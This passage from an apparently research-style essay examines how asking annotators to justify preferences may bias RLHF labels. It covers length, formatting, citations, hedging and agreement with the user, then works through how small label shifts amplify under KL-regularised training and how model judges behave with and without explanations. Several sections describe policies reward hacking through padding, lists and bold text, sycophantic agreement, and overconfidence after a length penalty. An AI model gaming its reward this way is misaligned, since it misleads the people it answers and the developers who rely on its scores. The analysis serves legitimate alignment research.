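Response order may have influenced HelpSteer2 annotators without their noticing. They preferred the second response they saw in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later response may have made a stronger impression, although stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. If order did affect their choices, it gave them no reason to write down.

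The figure for correctness also includes completeness, because the question covered both together. Only 16.0% of justifications discussed how truthful the responses were, while 63.7% discussed how informative they were. The model may have applied "truthful" narrowly, but many of the justifications in the correctness row were probably about how much a response covered. A longer response has an advantage on coverage even when both responses are accurate.

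The sample also leaves out some of the most interesting justifications. The researchers took each one from an annotator whose choice matched the overall preference, which excludes anyone who was outvoted. They also discarded the 7.6% of justifications that didn't state which response was better. Some of these rated the responses equally good, although the form had no such option. Both decisions make sense for training a model judge, but they remove people who may have preferred the response that was harder to defend.

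### When the justification has to be short

HelpSteer2 set no length limit on justifications, and they averaged 483 characters. HelpSteer3, with more than 40,000 pairs and over 6,400 annotators, limited them to one or two sentences, and the average fell to 215 characters. If short justifications made annotators favor the features that are easiest to describe, mentions of response length should have declined less than mentions of correctness.

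Wang and colleagues counted how many justifications in each dataset contained words from the same list. Words about correctness appeared in 67.7% of HelpSteer2 justifications and 49.4% of HelpSteer3 ones, and words about verbosity in 46.5% and 31.2%. Both shares fell by between a quarter and a third, as one would expect given that the HelpSteer3 justifications are shorter. The list has no words for tone, however, so the count doesn't measure whether annotators stopped mentioning it. The absolute percentages are also unreliable, because the HelpSteer2 paper had reported words about verbosity in only 4.0% of that dataset's justifications.

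The limit didn't reduce the total amount of writing, because HelpSteer3 annotators also had to explain each response's helpfulness score in 50–250 words. They couldn't mention the other response in these explanations, and their ranking was supposed to follow the scores, which made it harder to credit a response for what it left out. For example, an annotator could call the reply to the bereaved user concise, but couldn't say that it spares the user the other reply's section on leave policy.

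She also had checkboxes for specific faults, including missing information, repetition, irrelevant information, contradictions and awkward phrasing, but none for coldness or tactlessness. A long answer and a short one could therefore both lose points for a fault that the checkboxes already named.

Annotators seem to write about what the guidelines tell them to look for. The instructions for code asked them to check whether a program had enough comments. Words about verbosity appeared in 38.0% of justifications for code, compared with 31.3% for general prompts, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to that instruction. Code responses were also longer, which may have given annotators more reason to mention length.

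### Length

Annotators can comment on length as easily for a short response as for a long one, because "concise" is as familiar a word as "detailed". In HelpSteer2, 19.7% of justifications discussed how concise or focused the responses were. The classification doesn't record whether these comments were praise or criticism, so their frequency is weak evidence of whether length led annotators to favor the shorter or the longer response.

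Public votes show more clearly which way a feature moves preferences. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared answers from two anonymous assistants with web search. The researchers added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how each was related to winning, and the coefficient for length was 0.334. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, being longer by one unit on the researchers' normalized scale would therefore raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 58%.

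For questions that asked only for a fact, the coefficient was 0.156, which corresponds to about 54%. So the preference for length depended on the question, as Bu and colleagues suggested. Voters did not have to justify these votes, as with the forum upvotes in *A Long Way to Go*.

### Formatting

HelpSteer2's guidelines ranked formatting above clarity, which made formatting a good reason to give for a preference. Even so, only 13.5% of justifications discussed how well structured the responses were.

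Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for influential features without choosing them in advance. They represented each response's meaning as a list of numbers, subtracted one list from the other in each pair, and trained a small neural network to break the differences down into recurring features. This produced 32 features per dataset, about four of which applied to a typical pair. A language model then described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated how much each one changed a response's chance of being chosen, holding word count constant.

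In votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points. The researchers had removed math, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, so code blocks don't explain the effect. Human judges in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues also strongly preferred structured answers, though unlike the LMArena voters they had to justify their choices.

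People therefore seem to prefer formatted responses whether or not they justify their choices, although the two groups judged very different pairs. The voters' preference leaves less for the first view to explain. Justifying choices could still strengthen the preference on prompts where formatting is a bad idea, such as requests for condolence messages, and an average over thousands of conversations could hide this.

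### Citations

Citations are as easy to see as lists but take longer to check. An annotator can write "cites more sources" without opening any of them, but she has to read a source to find out whether it supports a claim.

Miroyan and colleagues found that answers with more citations tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.209. They then used a language model to check whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of about 0.27 and 0.29, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The irrelevant citations included pages on a loosely related subject and pages that said something subtly different from the claim, which a voter who only glanced at the link could easily miss.

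The researchers describe these results as correlations. Answers with many citations may also be more thorough, and voters may have liked the thoroughness. This would explain the result for supporting citations better than the result for irrelevant ones. Voters also seem to have distinguished between types of source. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, possibly because its articles are broad and not always current.

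In a separate comparison, the researchers treated citations as a possible source of bias. They put two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, into the general chatbot arena and hid the search version's inline citations. The two versions won at similar rates, 26% and 28%, and the rest were ties. In the arena for search questions, where citations were visible, the version without search won 29% of the time against assistants with search and lost 40%. This second result may have little to do with citations, since the questions there more often depended on recent information and the opponents were different.

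The first two views differ on how irrelevant citations affect annotators who must give reasons. If these annotators just look for something to cite, irrelevant citations should sway them even more. If having to give reasons makes them read more closely, irrelevant citations should sway them less, while supporting ones should sway them as much as before. Both HelpSteer projects told annotators to search the web when they needed to check facts, which should help. In HelpSteer2, 13.3% of justifications discussed how well supported the responses were, but we can't tell from that percentage whether the annotators had opened the sources.

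### Hedging

Hedging is easy to recognize and name, and annotators tend to dislike it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the data used to train an open reward model, which came from three sets of human preferences and one synthetic set. Phrases that express doubt appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

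They did not prefer displays of confidence, though. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, and people chose plain statements 9% more often than emphatic ones. An experiment with trivia questions suggests that a plain statement already sounds confident, so adding "I'm certain" does little to increase people's reliance on it. Twenty-five people saw questions about countries' capitals with only the beginning of each answer, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and looked up about 90% of the hedged answers.

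The reward model's preference was much stronger than the annotators'. On similar fragments, it gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of almost six points between plain and hedged openings would mean that people choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. The fragments didn't contain an answer, so they were unusual inputs for a model trained on full responses, and their scores may exaggerate how much it penalizes hedging in ordinary text.

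The results of Movva and colleagues also suggest that people's reaction to hedging depends on the setting:

- In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered a response's win rate by 14 points.
- On Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer gained 8 points.
- In PRISM, where people often discussed controversial topics, stating a definitive opinion instead of staying neutral cost 8 points, but refusing to give any personal opinion cost 14.
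- In Community Alignment, saying that the answer depended on the person's circumstances made almost no difference.

HelpSteer2's guidelines told annotators to prefer the response that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. In one example, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. Both responses state a wrong time, and the explanation gives the correct answer as 4 am or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. A response that said "it depends" and gave both times would have been the most accurate.

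The rule gives annotators an approved reason to choose a cautious answer, but we don't know how often they used it, because the classification of justifications had no category for hedging. The closest category, authoritativeness or assertiveness, came up in 0.3% of justifications.

Hedging is a problem for the simplest form of the first view, in which any easily named feature gains from being named. An annotator can fault a hedged answer as easily as praise it. The hedging bias was present in the datasets behind the older reward model and persisted in the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested.

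### Agreement with the user

Agreement with the user is a better test because it can influence people but seldom appears in their justifications. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) used features generated by a language model to predict which responses annotators preferred in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Annotators also tended to prefer truthful responses.

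In HelpSteer2, by contrast, only 0.3% of justifications discussed agreement with views the user had stated. If HelpSteer2's annotators were influenced as HH-RLHF's were, hardly any of them reported it. But an annotator can be influenced by agreement without giving a false reason. When the user is right, a response that agrees is also accurate, so the annotator can honestly cite accuracy.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate justified agreement from flattery. A language model judged how far each response agreed with a claim the user had made and whether that claim was valid. The researchers then compared how often the more agreeable response was preferred with how often the less agreeable one was.

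| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Annotators' overall preference for agreement is modest and partly justified. For valid factual claims, the more agreeable response had an advantage of about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The preference is more worrying for invalid claims about moral or personal matters, where the advantage was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable response to such claims.

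The justifications that Community Alignment collected may explain this last result. Annotators would find it hard to defend a choice with "It told her she was right" when she was wrong, so having to explain a choice might discourage them from rewarding flattery. That would be an advantage of asking for reasons, though the same pressure may also work against tact.

But the comparison can't establish this. Community Alignment's four responses came from a single model instructed to express diverse values, and its pairs were tied on agreeableness much more often than those in the other datasets. Ties don't explain the whole difference, because when they are excluded, the more agreeable response still won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The prompts, annotators and instructions also differed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a Chatbot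 Arena voter picks a personal favorite, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more explicitly about values.

Agreement with the user is therefore a counterexample to the idea that only easily named features get too much reward. The first view could still be right, since it doesn't have to explain every bias, but sycophancy isn't evidence for it. Sycophancy would support the second view if it turned out to be weaker when people must justify their choices.

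### Comparing reasons with choices

Movva and colleagues also checked whether annotators' explanations matched the features their method found. For 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, a model judge compared each explanation with the four or so features on which the two responses differed. The judge found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted features that did not apply to the pair.

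Annotators therefore often mention a real difference between the responses. The network that found the features had never seen their explanations, so the matches are good evidence that many explanations are more than stock phrases. But a match shows only that the annotator named a real difference, not that this difference decided her choice. If she chose the reply with the checklist because it was easier to defend, and then wrote "includes a checklist", her explanation would still count as a match.

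Annotators also mentioned some features far more often than others. The most mentioned feature matched 866 of the 5,000 explanations, and the least mentioned matched 32. These counts partly reflect how often each feature occurred. Correcting for that and then comparing the counts with each feature's effect on choices would show whether annotators name the features that move them.

Some of the strongest effects came from content rather than form. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, and offering practical steps instead of advice about mindset raised it by 17. Both features are easy to put into words, but an annotator who writes that a response "gives concrete steps" may be describing exactly what made it useful.

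The method also helps explain the low figures for tone in HelpSteer2, because people can express a preference only about something that varies. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses, which came from 21 different models, varied a lot in style, tone and willingness to answer, whereas Community Alignment's varied mostly in content. If most pairs in HelpSteer2 had similar tones, its annotators had little reason to mention tone, even if they might have noticed it in the two replies to the bereaved user.

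But methods that infer reasons from choices may also miss hard-to-name qualities. *Inverse Constitutional AI* describes a method that searches for a short list of written principles that lets a language model reproduce people's choices. The method can reveal biases that nobody mentioned, but only those that can be written as a principle. Movva and colleagues likewise kept only features whose descriptions passed a statistical check. Those features achieved about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices. The remaining third may include tact and anything else that a brief description or a list of 32 features leaves out.

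## How a small shift in labels becomes reward hacking

Having to give reasons may change annotators' choices by only a few percentage points, and mostly on close pairs. A short calculation can show how such a shift in the labels affects the finished policy. Its numbers are all invented, because none of the studies so far measured how justifying a choice changes annotators' feature weights.

### A worked example

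Suppose that annotators' choices depend on only two features, length and tact. When they don't have to justify their choices, each extra unit of length (say, 50 words) adds 0.3 to a response's score and each unit of tact adds 0.8. Having to justify a choice changes these weights to 0.6 and 0.5. Now take a pair in which one response is one unit longer and 0.8 units less tactful than the other. Its advantage is:

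Without justification: 0.3 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.34

With justification: 0.6 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that an annotator chooses the longer response rises from 41.6% to 55.0%. This 13.4-point rise is less than half the 31-point gap in the poster experiment, but it changes which response most annotators choose. Given enough such pairs, a reward model would learn the weights 0.6 and 0.5.

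The policy then trains against this reward model. Developers usually limit how far it can go by subtracting a KL penalty (short for Kullback-Leibler), which grows as the policy's responses become less like those of the starting policy. The policy maximizes:

average reward − b × KL divergence from the starting policy

The number b sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting policy multiplied by e^(reward / b).

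If a feature follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) in the starting policy, and is independent of the other features, multiplying by this factor slides the curve along without changing its width. The mean moves by:

weight × variance / b

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a more general version of this formula to study what happens when developers try to remove a bias. With b = 0.5, a variance of 4 for length and a variance of 1 for tact, the results are:

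| Labels | Length weight | Tact weight | Change in mean length | Change in mean tact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without justification | 0.3 | 0.8 | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| With justification | 0.6 | 0.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |

Responses grow by 240 words, compared with 120 under the original weights, and the gain in tact shrinks by more than a third. The average response is longer than about 99% of the starting policy's responses, up from 88%.

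Variance matters because training can only reinforce behavior the policy already sometimes produces. Most models write both short and long answers to similar prompts, so training has many long ones to favor. But if nearly all their condolence messages are equally bland, even a high reward weight on tact will not change them much.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on how much readers value the extra words. If they really do value every 50 words at 0.3, the longer policy is slightly better, with a gain of 2.24 compared with 2.00, but it achieves this by moving further from the starting policy. Raising b to about 0.65 would keep it as close to the starting policy as the other one, and its gain would be only 1.72. If the extra words are padding, only tact counts, and the gain falls from 1.28 to 0.80 while the biased reward model scores the change as a large improvement.

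### Where the assumptions fail

The most important assumption is that the features are independent. If they are correlated, pushing the policy toward one also moves the others. Suppose the starting policy's longer responses are usually less tactful, with a covariance of −1 (a correlation of −0.5). Under the original weights, length rises by 0.8 and tact by 1.0. Under the changed weights, length rises by 3.8 and tact falls by 0.2. The policy ends up less tactful than it started, although the reward model still rewards tact.

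If longer responses are usually more tactful, with a covariance of +1, tact rises by 2.2 under either set of weights, so asking annotators to justify their preferences makes no difference to tact. The harm in the example therefore depends on the correlation between length and tact, which is difficult to measure without a reliable measure of tact.

The assumption of a bell curve is less of a problem. It can't be exactly right for length, because if the starting policy averaged 150 words, about 7% of its responses in the example would have a negative number of words. It also doesn't suit features that are either present or absent, such as headings. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the change in a behavior without assuming a bell curve, as a covariance, in the starting policy, between that behavior and a function of the reward. For a behavior that is either present or absent,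 the change also depends on how much the behavior varies across the starting policy's responses, and it varies most when it appears in half of them.

Suppose 20% of the starting policy's responses have headings, and headings are unrelated to everything else that affects the score. With b still at 0.5, a bonus of 0.3 for headings raises the share of responses with headings to 31%, and a bonus of 0.6 raises it to 45%.

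The example also assumes that each extra unit of length adds the same reward, however long the response already is. Annotators mostly compare responses of ordinary length, so their choices provide little evidence about the very long ones the policy ends up writing. A person would probably tire of a condolence message that kept growing, but a reward model trained on few such messages may keep adding points. Lamparth and colleagues observe that real reward models don't add up features so simply.

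A reward model also may not learn the annotators' weights. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, for example, reward models usually favored longer versions that most people rejected. The formula also assumes that the policy has finished optimizing, but developers often stop training earlier, which would make both changes smaller. These assumptions make the exact figures unreliable, but the main concern remains that the policy responds to the weights on every prompt.

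### Less noise or different weights

On the second view, having to justify a choice makes annotators more careful. Suppose this only reduces random mistakes. Random mistakes pull every choice toward 50%, so having fewer of them raises all the weights by roughly the same factor. If the factor is 1.5, the weights in the example become 0.45 for length and 1.2 for tact, and the chance of choosing the longer response falls from 41.6% to 37.5%, so the tactful response wins by more. Raising all the weights by the same factor can't change which response gets the majority.

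After optimization, length rises by 3.6 and tact by 2.4, each 1.5 times as much as with the original weights. Developers can easily correct this by raising b from 0.5 to 0.75, because multiplying the whole reward by a number has the same effect as dividing b by it. Length then rises by 2.4 and tact by 1.6, as before.

Raising b can't correct a change in the ratio of the weights. With weights of 0.6 and 0.5, raising b to 1 brings the increase in length back down to 2.4, but it also cuts the increase in tact to 0.5. The policy's responses would be as long as those of the policy trained on unjustified labels, but much less tactful.

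Careful reading could also improve the ratio. If hurried annotators use length as a shortcut, having to justify their choices might reduce its weight to 0.2 and raise the weight of tact to 0.9. Length would then rise by 1.6 and tact by 1.8. The second view includes two separate claims, that annotators make fewer random mistakes and that they rely less on shortcuts. Agreement among annotators could rise in either case, so researchers need to compare the ratio of the weights with and without justifications to tell the two apart.

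*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) draws a similar distinction for another possible cause, stress among annotators. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but reports no experimental results. Like the inconsistencies that Ghafouri and colleagues found, the effects of stress would remain after averaging only if they were mostly in the same direction.

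In their model, the reward model learns from a mixture of annotators in different states, and the same reasoning applies if only some annotators are affected by having to give reasons. If half shift their weights as in the worked example and half don't, the longer response wins 48.3% of the time. The tactful reply still wins a majority of comparisons, but the reward model learns to score the two almost equally.

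### How length came to dominate reward

*A Long Way to Go*, an early study, shows how much a policy can raise its reward by writing longer answers. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three datasets with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. If the policy had mostly learned to write better answers, rewards should have risen within the bands.

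| Dataset | Source of preference labels | Mean length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain left within length bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | Forum upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | Automatic | 59 → 94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost the entire gain came from longer answers. Stack's answers were already close to the maximum length when training began, which may explain why length mattered less there.

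The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, model judges standing in for people preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. A length bias in the judges may explain part of these results, but not all. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT policy, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time, although these answers were longer than those of the policy trained on length. That policy must have learned something besides length, perhaps to be more descriptive.

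The labels favored longer responses only slightly. Always choosing the longer response would have matched 55.7% of the labels on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. But among responses to the same prompt, reward correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. WebGPT had the weakest preference for length in its labels and the strongest correlation in its reward model, so the reward models' bias was not proportional to the bias in the labels.

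Length may have been easier to learn than any other feature in the data. The reward models had low confidence on most pairs and high confidence mainly when one response was longer. Most of their confident mistakes came from scoring the longer response higher when people had chosen the shorter one. A change in labels that makes length slightly more predictive could therefore have a large effect if other features are hard to learn. It could also have little effect if the model already relies heavily on length.

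A stronger KL penalty shortened the answers but didn't make the policy much less dependent on length. Tripling the penalty on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120 and the gain in reward from 0.82 to 0.20. About 85% of that smaller gain still came from length. We would expect this from the worked example, where b affects how far the policy moves but not the ratio of the weights.

Changing the labels sometimes worked better. The researchers balanced the Stack data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting policy, and the model judges preferred its answers to the standard policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same balancing produced a reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD it hardly changed the correlation with length.

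These results are from 2023 and concern models that are small by current standards, and Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models prefer short answers. The experiment is still evidence that a policy can exploit a slight bias in its labels when nobody corrects for it.

### A few hundred biased pairs

*A Long Way to Go* used datasets that already had a length bias, so it can't show how much bias is needed to affect a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added a known amount of formatting bias. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the responses, and removed every example that contained bold text or a list. Then they added pairs in which the two responses differed only in formatting and the formatted one always won. They tested each reward model on 200 pairs per format, in which the responses also differed only in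 formatting. A model with no bias should choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Biased pairs added (share of data) | Chose bold text | Chose the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 of them. That was enough to make a reward model that had no preference for lists favor them more than three-quarters of the time.

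However, the added pairs were unusually effective. They differed only in formatting and always favored the formatted response, and the rest of the data contained no lists or bold text to counteract them. Annotators who lean slightly toward lists would produce a much less consistent signal, because the responses they compare also differ in content and the list sometimes loses. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 500 altered labels would have the same effect in HelpSteer3. The danger is greatest for features that rarely differ between the responses in a dataset, because a few pairs then determine their weight.

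Zhang and colleagues next trained policies with the biased reward models. In offline DPO, the starting model writes all the responses before training, and the policy learns from how the reward model ranks them. In online iterative DPO, the updated policy writes new responses for the reward model to rank in each round. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the online policy used bold text and lists about as much as the offline policy did after training on 60,000, and it used them even more in later rounds. Policies trained with PPO, which also collects new responses during training, were more biased than the offline policy as well.

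The difference suggests that the bias grows partly because repeated rounds of training reinforce it. Once lists become more common, the next round contains more of them to reward. Zhang and colleagues also reset the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy after each round, so in the online runs the penalty did not keep pulling the policy back toward its starting point.

They report that best-of-n sampling exploits the biases as well. This method leaves the policy unchanged, samples several responses from it, and shows the user only the one with the highest reward. If two drafts are equally good and only one has a list, a reward model that gives lists a higher reward will select that draft every time. Developers who avoid reinforcement learning could therefore still pass a bias in the labels on to users.

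Their explanation is that changing the format of a response is easier than improving its content. The same is probably true of other features that are easy to put into words. A policy can add a checklist to its reply to the bereaved user far more easily than it can learn to sound like someone who has experienced loss.

### What a length penalty leaves uncorrected

Subtracting points for length is the obvious remedy for a policy that writes too much, but it only partly undoes the effect of justifications. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.3 per unit reduces the weight of length from 0.6 to 0.3. If the features are independent, length then rises by 2.4, as it would have without justifications. Tact still rises by only 1.0 instead of 1.6, because the penalty doesn't restore the weight that tact lost.

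With only two features, a developer could repair this too. Raising the penalty to about 0.41 would restore the original ratio between length and tact, and lowering b to about 0.31 would then restore both original increases. But the developer would need to know the ratio from before annotators had to give reasons, and can't learn it from the justified labels. In a real reward model, lowering b would also increase the effect of every other feature, including headings and citations that might have gained weight for the same reason.

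A penalty can also make something else worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a recent Skywork reward model, using three strengths of length penalty, including zero. They repeated each run four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the policy expressed (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
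| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz | 56% | 41% |

Without a penalty, confidence and quiz accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have thought the correction had worked.

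Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias redirects the policy toward another. A length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and reward models already tend to score confident answers highly. In the formula, the link is again a covariance, here between length and confidence. If longer responses tend to sound less confident, pushing the policy toward shorter ones makes it sound more confident, even if the weight on confidence stays the same.

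But the increase in confidence is small next to the 15-point loss of accuracy. Some of that loss may have come from giving the policy less room to work out an answer. The researchers also trained only one small policy with one reward model, and they found no significant change in sycophancy.

Some evidence suggests that substitution also occurs in reward models. Zhang and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, though not biases toward formatting. The retrained model had a weaker preference for bold text than the original (77.5% versus 95.5%) but a stronger preference for lists (84% versus 68.5%).

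A developer can easily miss such changes. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method for removing length bias on five reward models. Across all the responses in one test set, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four most recent models now favored shorter ones, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. The correlation among responses to the same prompt matters more for training, because a policy improves its reward by changing how it answers a given prompt.

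They also prove that no score from a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere, even if the test includes the true quality of every response. How the policy changes depends partly on which features occur together in the starting policy's responses, and this can differ between two starting policies even when the reward model and test set are the same. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward bias, and none reported enough evidence to rule out this substitution.

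They recommend training a policy briefly with the corrected reward, or using best-of-n sampling, and then checking at least the length, confidence, sycophancy and quality of the answers. A team worried about justifications would also have to check qualities that are hard to put into words, such as tact. No program can count tact, so the team would have to ask people to compare condolence messages from the new and old policies and say which they would rather receive, without asking them why.

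## Model judges that must explain their verdicts

Once an annotator has justified her choice between the replies to the bereaved user, researchers can't find out what she would have chosen without having to justify it, because she will remember the first round. With a model judge, researchers can run the same comparison with and without a request for an explanation, and nothing carries over between the runs. Models now supply many preference labels, so the results bear directly on the reward models trained on those labels, but they are only an analogy for human annotators.

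### Checking answers against a reference

*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) tested model judges on factual questions. The judge saw a question, a model's answer and a reference answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. When GPT-3.5 had to explain its verdicts, they agreed with human annotators' verdicts at a kappa of 0.95, but kappa fell to 0.72 when it could write only "True" or "False". If about half the answers were correct, that is a drop from roughly 97% agreement to 86%. The bare verdicts were also less stable, with 13% changing when the researchers repeated the evaluation.

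This is a large effect for a small change to a prompt, although the paper gives no sample size for the comparison. It is also unclear why the explanations helped. Badshah and Sajjad found no significant difference between a judge that gave its reasons first and one that gave its verdict first. A language model writes its output in order, so reasons that follow a verdict cannot have influenced it. The benefit may therefore come from the request for an explanation rather than from working through the reasons. Or the True-or-False prompt may have made the judge worse for some unrelated reason.

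GPT-3.5 judged 100 answers five times each and gave each answer the same verdict every time, but its explanations often cited different facts. The facts that changed from one explanation to the next probably did not determine the verdict.

Some reasons were false. For example, Mistral 7B, a smaller judge, rejected a correct answer naming Hermann Müller as the German foreign minister who signed the Treaty of Versailles, on the grounds that the foreign minister had been Gustav Stresemann. In a sample of the judges' errors, Badshah and Sajjad also found that judges sometimes overrated elaborate answers and undervalued short, correct ones. All these judges had to explain their verdicts, so the requirement did not remove length bias.

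The judges also depended heavily on the reference answers. On one set of multi-step reasoning questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 38% of Mistral's answers when it had the references and 83% when it didn't. People accepted 40%. Someone comparing condolence messages has no reference answer, so the gain in kappa is better evidence about fact-checking than about judging tact.

### Easy pairs and close pairs

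Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave 13 model judges six answers to each of 650 questions, without reference answers, and had them compare every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A judge was inconsistent on a pair if reversing the order changed which answer it preferred, or turned a preference into a tie. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set, but all from the same model in the hard set, where they were therefore much closer in quality.

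The researchers then repeated the test with a prompt that listed the same criteria but told the judges not to explain. The table shows the share of inconsistent pairs for six of the judges.

| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, not explained | Hard, explained | Hard, not explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
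| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

On easy pairs, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent when they stopped explaining their verdicts. On hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Feng and colleagues suggest that weaker models need explanations more. This doesn't account for GPT-4o mini, which was one of the least consistent judges on hard pairs but became more consistent without explanations.

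The contrast is sharpest in mathematics, where 12 of the 13 judges were more consistent on easy pairs when they explained their verdicts, but nine were more consistent on hard pairs when they didn't. Although a judge can check each step of a solution, there may be no real difference to explain when both solutions are correct. A judge that gives only a verdict may call a tie in both orders, whereas one that must give reasons may find a minor point in favor of whichever solution comes first. The study did not test this possibility. If it is right, asking for reasons can create a preference where there should be none, and this would happen on the same close pairs where an annotator's preference is slight.

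A judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always picking the longer answer. Across the 13 judges, the less consistent ones tended to make more errors on questions with known answers, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But this is a comparison between different judges, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 became more accurate when it stopped explaining.

The prompts may also have limited the effect of requiring explanations. Both versions told judges to ignore length but to consider depth and level of detail, which longer answers can more easily provide, and neither mentioned tone. So a judge comparing the replies to the bereaved user would already have had criteria for preferring the one with the checklist, whether or not it had to explain its verdict.

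### Reasons fixed in advance and reasons exchanged in debate

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges were changing their criteria from pair to pair. To test this, they had a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers, and inconsistency fell by 16.1%.

An annotator who writes a new justification for every pair has the same freedom to change her criteria. She can praise one response for being thorough and the next for being brief, and both justifications will look reasonable. Fixing the criteria beforehand would prevent this, but it could also make the judge neglect hard-to-name qualities more consistently, because if the rubric leaves out a quality such as tact, the judge will ignore it in every comparison.

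Explanations can also do harm when one judge builds on another's. In a debate setup called ChatEval, several copies of the same model discussed each pair before voting. With Qwen3-4B, the share of inconsistent pairs rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easy set and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the hard set. In one debate about tektites, glassy objects formed by meteorite impacts, the first copy wrongly claimed there was no evidence that the Chicxulub impact had produced any. The others accepted this and added their own arguments, and the group chose the worse answer.

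Debate was worse than judging without explanations in some cases, but with Qwen3-30B it lowered inconsistency on hard pairs from 64.9% to 51.8%. A single Qwen3-30B judge that explained its own verdicts did better still, at 41.3%. Showing annotators one another's justifications before they choose could cause the same problem as in the tektite debate, although people may be more willing than models to object.

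### Reasoning and padded answers

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared small Qwen3 judges with this thinking mode on and off. They used RewardBench and showed each pair of responses in both orders. These are the accuracy figures for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (4 billion).

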